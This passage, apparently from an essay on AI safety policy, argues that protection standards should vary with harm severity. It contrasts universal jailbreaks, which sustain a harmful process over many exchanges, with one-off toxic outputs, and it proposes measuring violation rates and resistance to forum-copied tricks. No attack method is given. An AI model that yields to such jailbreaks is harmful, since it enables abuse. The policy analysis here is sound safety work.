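The severity argument therefore justifies different standards for different categories, but it justifies weak protection only where each failure is small and hard to repeat at scale. Davies excludes one-off toxic outputs from the institute's definition of a universal jailbreak, which must support a harmful process over many exchanges. For gore or hate speech, the single output is the harm, so developers should measure how often violations occur in ordinary use and how well the model resists tricks that anyone can copy from a forum. Those standards are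 much easier to meet than withstanding five hours of expert attack, but a model that answers a malicious request without any jailbreak doesn't meet them.
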